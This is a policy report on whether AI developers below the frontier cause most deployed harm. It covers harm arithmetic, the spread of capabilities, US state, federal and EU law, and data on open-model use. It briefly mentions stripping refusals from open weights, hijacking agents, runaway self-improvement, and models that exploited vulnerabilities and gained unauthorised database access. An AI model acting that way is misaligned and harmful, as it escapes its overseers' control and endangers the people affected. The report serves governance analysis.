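# Safety risks from AI developers below the frontier

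## Which developers are below the frontier, and how deployed risk is counted

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend the most on training artificial intelligence (AI) models that write, program and act on a user's behalf, and they release the most capable ones. Thousands of other firms, universities and individuals train cheaper models, modify existing ones or build products on them. Most AI safety law and most voluntary commitments by companies concern the few developers at the top. Whether most of the harm also comes from their models depends partly on how models are used and how they fail, and partly on what one chooses to count.

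The word "frontier" has no fixed boundary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, without specifying a number of parameters or amount of training computation, so the boundary moves as technology improves. Legislators have often preferred a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Capability is the better guide for counting harm, so a frontier developer here is a company that trains models at or near the highest general capability of the day. A below-frontier developer is anyone else who trains, modifies or builds products on AI models. The label applies to the company, so even an old or small model from OpenAI counts as a frontier developer's model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly recommends that statutes cover large developers rather than particular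 models.

A developer's control over a model after release matters as much as the model's capability. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A closed model is reachable only through services its developer controls. Few safeguards, the measures that keep a model from causing or assisting harm, survive an open release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filters and account bans all require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Refusal training stays in the model, but a person who has the weights can often undo it easily.

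### The groups below the frontier

Fast followers train large general-purpose models that match frontier ones after a delay, and many publish the weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models of September 2026. Looking back on 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models and far more makers of open-weight models, and observed that only the most successful open models have any users.

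Other people adapt and host those models. Makers of derivative models take another developer's open weights and train them further, perhaps to suit a language or profession or to remove refusals. Hosts serve models to users, whether or not they trained them, and each host decides which filters to apply.

App builders turn models into products such as companion chatbots, loan-scoring tools and hospital triage assistants. Some run open weights, while others pay to call a closed model through an application programming interface (API). Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that much of the fine-tuning and many of the guardrails in ChatGPT or the Claude app may be absent when another company uses the same model by API, and that safety then becomes that company's responsibility. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, judge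 that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance the capability frontier. A regulator looking for new dangerous abilities therefore has little reason to examine these products, even though a product can harm its users without having any new ability.

Specialised scientific developers, often academic, build models for a single field. They can work with very little computation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structure, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same period, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They single out specialised biology models as an exception to the rule that dangerous capabilities need large training runs. (*Frontier* has a wider meaning for some writers: *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also includes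 the leading models in specialised domains, which would move some of these tools to the other side of the line.)

Several of these actors can contribute to a single product. For example, one company publishes a model's weights, a hobbyist modifies them, a host serves the result, and an app builder sells it under a new name. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, complains that policy proposals too often assume that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream.

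### Two claims about where the harm is

This report tests the claim that most deployed risk, meaning the expected harm from AI systems in use, comes from developers whom frontier rules do not reach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, made a narrower claim in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." He was referring to a strong Chinese model with weak safeguards, whereas the claim tested here also covers weak models in badly designed apps.

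The rival view gives most weight to catastrophic risk, a small chance of very large harm such as mass casualties, and holds that this risk starts at the frontier. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a LessWrong post by a writer who works for a company serving open-weight models, argues that the main danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it, and that only frontier laboratories have the models and computing power for that. Frontier developers' voluntary safety frameworks have a similar emphasis. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of the published frameworks deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyberattack and autonomous behaviour. Only a minority cover matters such as child sexual exploitation. Existing law can address some of the harms that most frameworks leave out.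 Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) notes that many foreseeable misuses, including identity fraud, are already illegal.

Someone could accept both claims by holding that below-frontier systems do most of the everyday damage while frontier systems pose the worst tail risks. The claims conflict only when both kinds of harm are added into a single total.

### Counting expected harm

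For any collection of AI systems, expected harm over a year is

H = Σ nᵢ × fᵢ × sᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of uses of system i, fᵢ the chance that a use ends in harmful failure, and sᵢ the average severity of such a failure. Harmful failure here includes helping a user to hurt somebody else.

Now let below-frontier systems have a share u of all use, and let them fail k times as often as frontier systems. With N uses in total, a frontier failure rate f and equal severity s, below-frontier harm is uN × kf × s and frontier harm is (1 − u)N × f × s. The common terms cancel, and the below-frontier share of harm is

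uk / (uk + 1 − u)

which exceeds half when k is greater than (1 − u)/u. If the two groups split use evenly, any excess failure rate will do. At a quarter of use, below-frontier systems must fail more than three times as often; at a tenth, more than nine times; at a hundredth, more than 99 times. Where their failures are also m times as severe, km takes the place of k.

The answer is sensitive to the inputs, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people use frontier systems 900 million times in a year, with one harmful failure per million uses, and other systems 100 million times, with ten per million. Frontier systems would cause 900 harmful failures and the others 1,000. The other systems would then account for 10% of use but about 53% of the harm, and the claim under test would hold.

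A 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe at the frontier, as severe as 10 million ordinary harms, would add 10,000 expected harms. This would raise the frontier total to 10,900 and lower the below-frontier share to about 8%. For below-frontier systems to account for most of the expected harm again through ordinary failures alone, they would have to fail more than 109 times as often as frontier systems.

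In this example, the frontier ranks ahead once the yearly chance of a catastrophe of that size passes one in 100,000. Nobody can measure a probability that low for an event that has never happened. To defend the claim under test, a sceptic cannot merely think the catastrophe unlikely, but must either put its yearly chance below one in 100,000 or refuse to add speculative harms to observed ones. Strauss and colleagues lean towards refusing, since they criticise a philosophy that gives speculative future dangers priority over immediate concerns. The calculation cannot settle whether to add the two kinds of harm, because that depends on how to act on poorly founded probabilities.

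For the everyday part of the count, u depends on whether a "use" is a message, a conversation or a week-long task by an agent. It also depends on how apps that run on closed frontier models are counted. If they are counted by the underlying model, u is small, but it grows if they are counted by the company that designed the product, wrote its instructions and chose its filters. Counting by company suits harms that come from the product's design, such as a companion app that keeps lonely teenagers talking at night, while counting by model suits harms that any app on the same model would have produced.

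k also isn't a fixed property of the systems, because people with bad intentions can choose which system to use. Goemans and colleagues expect malicious users to turn to open-weight models as these get better, rather than break a closed model's safeguards. If so, a laboratory test that gives both kinds of system the same requests will understate the difference in actual harm, because in real use the dangerous requests will go disproportionately to the models that refuse least. Some of the apparent success of frontier safeguards would then come from malicious users moving to other models.

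An average failure rate also doesn't show quality dispersion, the extent to which providers of the same kind of product differ in quality or safety. In an invented example, ten hosts have equal traffic. Nine fail once per million uses and the tenth fails 91 times per million. The average is ten per million, the figure used above, but one host causes 91% of the harm. A minimum-performance floor, a level of safety or quality that every provider must meet to sell or operate, would remove most of that harm without requiring changes from the other nine hosts. A procurement standard, a requirement that a buyer sets for what it purchases, would affect the worst host only if that host wanted the buyer's business. If all ten hosts failed at the average rate, a floor would have to change every one of them to remove as much harm.

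### How a frontier hazard moves down

The catastrophe in the example came from the frontier, but the same risk can later come from developers below it. In a model by Pilz and colleagues, hardware converts money into computation and algorithms convert computation into performance, so p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where p is performance, i is the sum invested, and fₕ and fₐ are the yields of the hardware and the algorithms. As both improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If a dangerous capability appears at some level of performance, the largest investor reaches it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual, by which time the largest investor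 has advanced further. The rival claim is right that new hazards start at the frontier, but those hazards later spread to people whom frontier rules never covered.

In the basic model, each party can use only the AI models it has trained itself. But when one fast follower releases open weights, every host and modifier gains the capability at once. The delay before this happens, called the capability lag, is the time between a frontier model's release and the release of a below-frontier model that performs as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the average lag for open models at four months as of May 2026.

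If, after that point in the invented example, the same 0.1% yearly chance also applies to below-frontier systems, their total becomes 11,000, compared with 10,900 for the frontier, and the ranking reverses again.

The chance may not be the same. It could be higher because more people have the capability and there are fewer safeguards around it, or lower because the lag gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time. During that time, those with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before others can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues think this may work for software but doubt it for biology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Some catastrophic risks may hardly transfer to followers at all. For example, danielms argues that a follower with the same model but a fraction of the computing power does not inherit the danger of runaway self-improvement. Transfer is most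 plausible for misuse, because a person only needs to run the model.

A developer can be only a short time behind the leader and still be much less capable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, from the capability gap, which is the difference in their abilities today. In its model, a follower advances through its own research and closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month as the leader's knowledge spreads. When the leader speeds up, the gap can widen while the lag shrinks. The lag is the more useful measure for a hazard that appears at a fixed level of ability.

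Models can also gain capabilities by means other than training. Kembery (2024) warned in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that oversight based on large, visible computing clusters would miss small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight models. One way to augment a model is to use more computation when it answers. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique of this kind that brought a four-billion-parameter Qwen model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

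Catching up also affects everyday harm, through u. Many tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model is no more useful. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes earlier work by the same researchers in which models on a constant training budget eventually converge with frontier models on measures with an upper bound. A cheap model near the ceiling is good enough for a customer-service bot or a content filter, so price gives buyers a reason to move their use below the frontier.

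### The thin evidence on everyday failures

Estimating k requires research on how AI products behave in ordinary use, and leading institutions publish little of it. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 as safety and reliability research, then sorted these by topic. The companies' work increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. They also searched titles and abstracts across the whole collection for high-stakes subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright. After they divided credit for joint papers, 67 company papers qualified, or 4% of the companies' generative AI output. Only eight dealt with misinformation,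 nine with medical settings and six with behavioural effects such as flattery and persuasion. None of those six examined addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

Universities reached just 6%, so corporate incentives cannot be the whole explanation, though Strauss and colleagues give them much of the blame. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words, and published papers leave out research that companies keep private. More important for the claim under test, the sample includes no small app makers or Chinese fast followers, so it cannot show whether such developers fail more often. The study found little or no published research on how widely or how well companies that build on an API put guardrails in place, which helps explain why so few people know.

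On forums about AI safety careers, a contributor who works in software security made a similar argument about staffing, objecting to the common advice that safety specialists should join frontier laboratories. The contributor argued that a laboratory cannot see which data, permissions and users a customer will connect to its model, and that some failures, such as an attacker hijacking an agent's goals, occur only after that connection exists. There is a precedent in banking, where American supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk made each bank answerable for the models it uses, even when a vendor built them. This analogy concerns who should manage risk and does not measure where most harm occurs. The contributor also conceded that some specialists, above all those who study the internal workings of models, do more good near the frontier, and that capabilities that could cause mass casualties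 call for safeguards at the laboratories, because no customer could repair the damage afterwards.

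## Who the frontier AI laws cover

Laws aimed at catastrophic AI risk mostly put duties on the AI laboratories. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should publish a safety framework and put it into practice. The tests for which developers a law covers are based on training computation and company size, and they exclude most of those who host models, modify them or build apps with them.

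### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other modifications. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

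A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it secures unreleased weights and how it handles models that only its own staff use. Every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that internal use. The law does not prescribe particular tests.

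A frontier developer with less revenue has far fewer duties. It must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, by Gluck for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large frontier developers. A smaller one that skips its transparency report therefore faces no fine under that provision. Developers that have trained only weaker models have no duties. The law encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving general-purpose models below the computing threshold.

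SB 53 is narrower than its own early drafts and its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safeguards and outside audits before release and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. While SB 53 was in the legislature, its drafters raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed the third-party audit requirement and raised the threshold for reportable incidents.

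By a rough calculation, the higher revenue threshold exempted a small group of well-funded startups. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. A company with revenue between $100 million and $500 million could afford such a run only by spending a large part of its income or, more likely, its investors' money. Neither version covered companion apps or small hosts.

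New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, has the same computing and revenue thresholds. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research by universities. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Large frontier developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners and share the cost of the programme. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

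Illinois has since enacted SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's SB 53, counts SB 315 among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

California and New York also limit the kind of harm a framework must address. Their shared definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to about $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or crime that the model commits without meaningful human involvement, or a model evading its developer's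 or user's control. Harm that a chatbot does to its users one at a time does not meet this definition, however many users it harms, so much of the everyday harm from frontier developers' own products also falls outside the framework duties.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers far more developers. Its basic duties apply to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, whatever their revenue. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the California threshold, as the usual sign that a model is general-purpose. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the provider releases the model under a free and open licence, it needs only the copyright policy and the data summary.

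The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open models are not exempt at this level. Systemic risk is broader than California's catastrophic risk because it includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

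A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and its number of business customers and other users in the EU. A widely used model from a below-frontier developer could therefore face the full duties, which can't happen in California or New York without a change to those states' thresholds.

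The Act also regulates particular uses of AI, regardless of who trained the underlying model. For example, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and systems that decide on credit belong to a high-risk category with its own requirements.

### How three developers fare

The laws clearly cover OpenAI. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite outside estimates from October 2025 that put the training compute of some of its recent models above 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue is in the billions of dollars. It must publish a framework and report incidents under the California and New York laws, and it must meet the systemic-risk duties in Europe.

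DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reported that its December 2024 model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or word fragment) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of these numbers by six, a common approximation of training computation, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. V3 is therefore outside both state laws. In Europe, if V3 qualifies as an open release, DeepSeek needs only the copyright policy and the data summary, unless the Commission designates the model. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models also fell below California's threshold, although American government testers had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models.

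A Chinese developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would be a frontier developer under SB 53, which has no explicit exemption for foreign companies. Its further duties would depend on who owned it, because the revenue test for large developers includes affiliates' revenue. Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models, would therefore qualify as large, while an independent laboratory with the same model and modest sales would have to provide only transparency and incident reports. The law could be hard to enforce against a company with no American office or assets.

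State frontier laws don't apply to a small company that sells a companion app and has trained no large model itself, whether it pays for access to a closed model or runs open weights on rented servers. This is true even if it removes every filter. The company also doesn't become the provider of a general-purpose model in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The company must still obey Europe's rules on how AI is used, consumer law and, in some American states, laws on companion chatbots.

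It is less clear whether California's SB 53 covers makers of derivative models. The law counts the computation used for both original training and later modifications. Read literally, it might treat a hobbyist who slightly fine-tuned an open-weight model already above 10²⁶ operations as having trained a frontier model, and the hobbyist would then owe a transparency report. On a narrower reading, only the modifier's own computation counts, and the law excludes nearly every derivative model. European regulators, by contrast, have set a numerical threshold for modifications.

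It is also hard to say which developers are above 10²⁶ operations today, because they rarely disclose their training computation. The estimates from October 2025 put only a few models over the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and Singer and Phillips-Robins expected other major laboratories to follow soon. Anthropic has since published a compliance framework under SB 53, which only large frontier developers are required to do. A training run at the threshold costs about $140 million, so the leading American laboratories have probably all crossed it by now. It is less clear whether the Chinese fast followers have. New York's law requires the state to publish a list of registered large frontier developers, which should settle part of the question.

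### Federal vetting and the three bills

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Conner (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that by October the reviews amounted to a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework behind the reviews, and Conner listed which models it covers as an open question.

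In August the framework reportedly exempted American open-weight models. If so, an American developer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights. An exemption would help American open models compete with Chinese ones, which the US government can't easily review before release anyway. But it makes little sense as a safety rule, because it would exempt the models that are hardest to correct after release.

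The SI Force, a White House body, has also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison of federal proposals for the newsletter Transformer. California's legislators removed a requirement for this kind of audit from SB 53. The deadline applies only to frontier developers, so a company that serves or modifies their open-weight models has no matching obligation.

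Congress has three main proposals before it, none of them law. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public coverage test. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that also dealt with subjects well away from frontier safety, such as the disclosure of layoffs linked to AI, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the tiers in the July version, with revenue and spending measured over 36 months and affiliates included:

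| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; reports of catastrophic risk |
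| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

Spending is a better guide to a laboratory's ambitions than revenue, but the bill requires both. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a LessWrong post on the earlier draft, points out that a revenue floor lets very well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell avoid stricter requirements. Its example is Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Such a company could spend billions of dollars on a frontier model and still have only the lowest tier's obligations.

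Under the July version, regulators could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If training became more efficient and a dangerous model needed only 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would not cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its capabilities, because the bill does not define it as a frontier model.

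Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own frontier rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but left them free to regulate uses of AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, and the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards.

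Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes its target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, presents it as a bill for "frontier labs" and gives no computing or revenue figure. The definition of a covered company will matter more in these two bills than in California's SB 53, because a company just above the line could lose the right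 to release a product, rather than having to publish documents.

### The case for starting at the frontier

A regulator can read a few companies' safety frameworks closely and question the people who wrote them, but it could not do this for thousands of app makers. The SAFE AI Act's plan to station evaluators inside companies would also be impossible on that scale. A frontier developer that spends $140 million on one training run can also afford an audit, while the same bill might bankrupt a startup with ten employees. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors cited relief for smaller innovators as one argument for the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

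New hazards are another reason. Ziosi and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Some proposals concern activities that make most sense to monitor at the leading laboratories. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

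Ziosi and colleagues see producing evidence as the main purpose of SB 53. Frontier companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they find and gives public bodies a way to check it. The argument is good even if most deployed risk is below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind, so an incident report from a leading laboratory gives some warning of what anyone may soon be able to download. But the state laws give nobody any power over the developers and hosts who will spread the capability next, so the warning is useful only where defenders don't need their cooperation.

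### What a computing threshold misses

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, warned against relying on training computation alone. It also considered thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, a model's measured capabilities and its effects in use, such as its number of users. Training computation is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can roughly check it. But it measures the resources used in training, which are an imperfect guide to capability. As the previous section described, better algorithms let later developers reach the same capability with less computation, and a small model can gain a lot from extra computation when it answers.

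SB 53 literally follows the advice by adding a second threshold, but this revenue test only removes developers from the group selected by the computing test. It exempts companies from the full duties if they are too small to bear them, and does not extend the law to a capable model trained with 10²⁵ operations. To cover that model, a law needs another way to include it, such as the European Commission's power to designate models based on their abilities or reach.

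Lowering the threshold, the other obvious remedy, has met resistance. In October 2026, David Sacks, a venture investor and former White House adviser on AI, criticized a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic, which set the frontier threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

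"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration if it means today's companies. On the assumptions used earlier, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, and most startups adapt existing models for far less. The word "eventually" is fairer, because computation keeps getting cheaper and a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies each year. How much this would hurt them depends on what the law required. Publishing a short report with each release would be a small burden for a startup, but needing a licence might stop it from ever releasing anything. A revenue floor like California's would address much of Sacks's objection.

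Sacks and the California experts describe two effects of the same fixed threshold. As computation gets cheaper, ordinary companies cross the threshold, and as algorithms improve, dangerous models can stay below it. Raising the threshold spares more startups but misses more of the capable models, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold avoids both errors, so any fixed one needs regular revision.

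California has a slow process for updating its definitions. Its Department of Technology must review them each year from January 2027 and can recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. New York's regulator can make rules itself. Neither arrangement would bring the companion-app company from the earlier example under the law. The company trains no large model of its own, so it would not be covered at any computing threshold.

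## How widely open-weight models are used, and whose systems appear in incident records

A law that doesn't cover the companion-app company misses much of the deployed risk only if many people use systems like that company's. Nobody publishes u, the share of AI use that goes to below-frontier systems. The available data count downloads, text passing through a few commercial services, money spent and people signed in, and the resulting estimates range from about a tenth to more than three-quarters. Most of them compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly matches the split between below-frontier and frontier systems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma are open-weight models from frontier developers, and many below-frontier products run on closed models.

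### Downloads from Hugging Face

Developers publish and download most open-weight models through Hugging Face, a company whose online Hub held 2.96 million of them in August 2026. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads, more than any other country's. It also reported that unaffiliated developers' share of downloads had risen from 17% to 39% by 2025, while companies' share had fallen from about 70% to 37%.

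The figures for unaffiliated developers come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used records of 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. These developers' share was 16.5% up to 2022, rose to 34.0% in 2023 and 39.6% in 2024, then slipped to 38.7% in 2025. The rise followed the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator for which thousands of hobbyists made add-ons in particular artistic styles, so the 39% is not evidence that individuals now train rivals to ChatGPT.

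Longpre and colleagues give a much lower figure for China than Hugging Face's 41%. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models less than a year old, just ahead of American developers at 15.8%. Their figure for China is probably lower partly because they credit each download to whoever uploaded the file. If volunteers compress a Chinese model and repost it, downloads of that version are credited to the volunteers. Three groups that repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of the downloads in the ranking.

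A narrower study, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), covers about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and leaves out the image generators and search tools. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had been downloaded 942.1 million times, about twice as often as Meta's Llama. Qwen accounted for 46% of downloads of all the Chinese, American and European models in the study. It was also the base for 69% of the new derivative models uploaded in February.

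Qwen's lead has grown since. Another Hugging Face report, published in August, counted about 2.045 billion downloads from the Hub in 2026 for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba's own figure is 3 billion, but sources disagree about what it covers. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes it as six months of downloads, while CCPIT describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms, including China's ModelScope.

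Counts of Qwen derivatives also vary. Constellation Research quotes the August report's figure of 151,448, which is 2.6 times Meta's total, with 180 to 210 more added each day. Alibaba claims over 300,000. In the spring, Hugging Face counted 113,000, or over 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. By any of these counts, more developers build on Qwen than on any other open family.

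### Why downloads are not use

We can't calculate u from these figures, because nobody downloads closed models. The figures are also poor measures of how much people use open models.

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, and software makes many of those requests automatically. Programmers often set up tests that fetch a small model every time someone changes the code. The tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, fetch OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Longpre and colleagues reduced the problem by counting at most one download per user per model per day, dropping models with fewer than 200 downloads, and ignoring downloads of models more than a year old. Even so, the revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* treats downloads as a proxy for attention and reuse, not as a measure of deployment.

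Downloads can also understate use. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once, keep the copy on its own servers and never contact Hugging Face again. Hugging Face would then record one download, however many customers the company serves.

Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report. The August report's most downloaded example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that search software can compare them. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, three-quarters as many as the whole Qwen family. It cannot generate text, so it cannot advise anyone on making a weapon. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of those 25 dated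 from 2022.

Large, well-known models account for a small share of open-model downloads. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) reports that Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the most capable open models.

Lambert and Brand argue that downloads are a guide to trends because all the available usage data correlate strongly with them. Downloads and data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, both show the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but they differ for some individual developers. Llama still had the second-highest download total in March 2026, although its share of tokens among OpenRouter's ten leading open models had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 that reached 27.2% of those tokens by January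 2026, with hardly any downloads. Downloads are therefore better evidence of which models developers build on than of which ones people use.

### Tokens, spending and users

OpenRouter can measure use more directly because its customers' requests pass through its own systems. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of that period and 78% in the week of November 23. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August on a similar service from the web-hosting company Vercel. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that one reason for the switch is that both open-weight and closed models can handle tasks of less than eight hours.

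Closed models still received almost three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, nearly the reverse of the split by tokens. This implies that customers paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones. Whether the token share or the spending share is the better estimate of u depends on the harm. Customers probably reserve expensive models for harder and more valuable work, where a mistake may do more damage, but a cheap model can just as easily give a bad answer to a vulnerable person.

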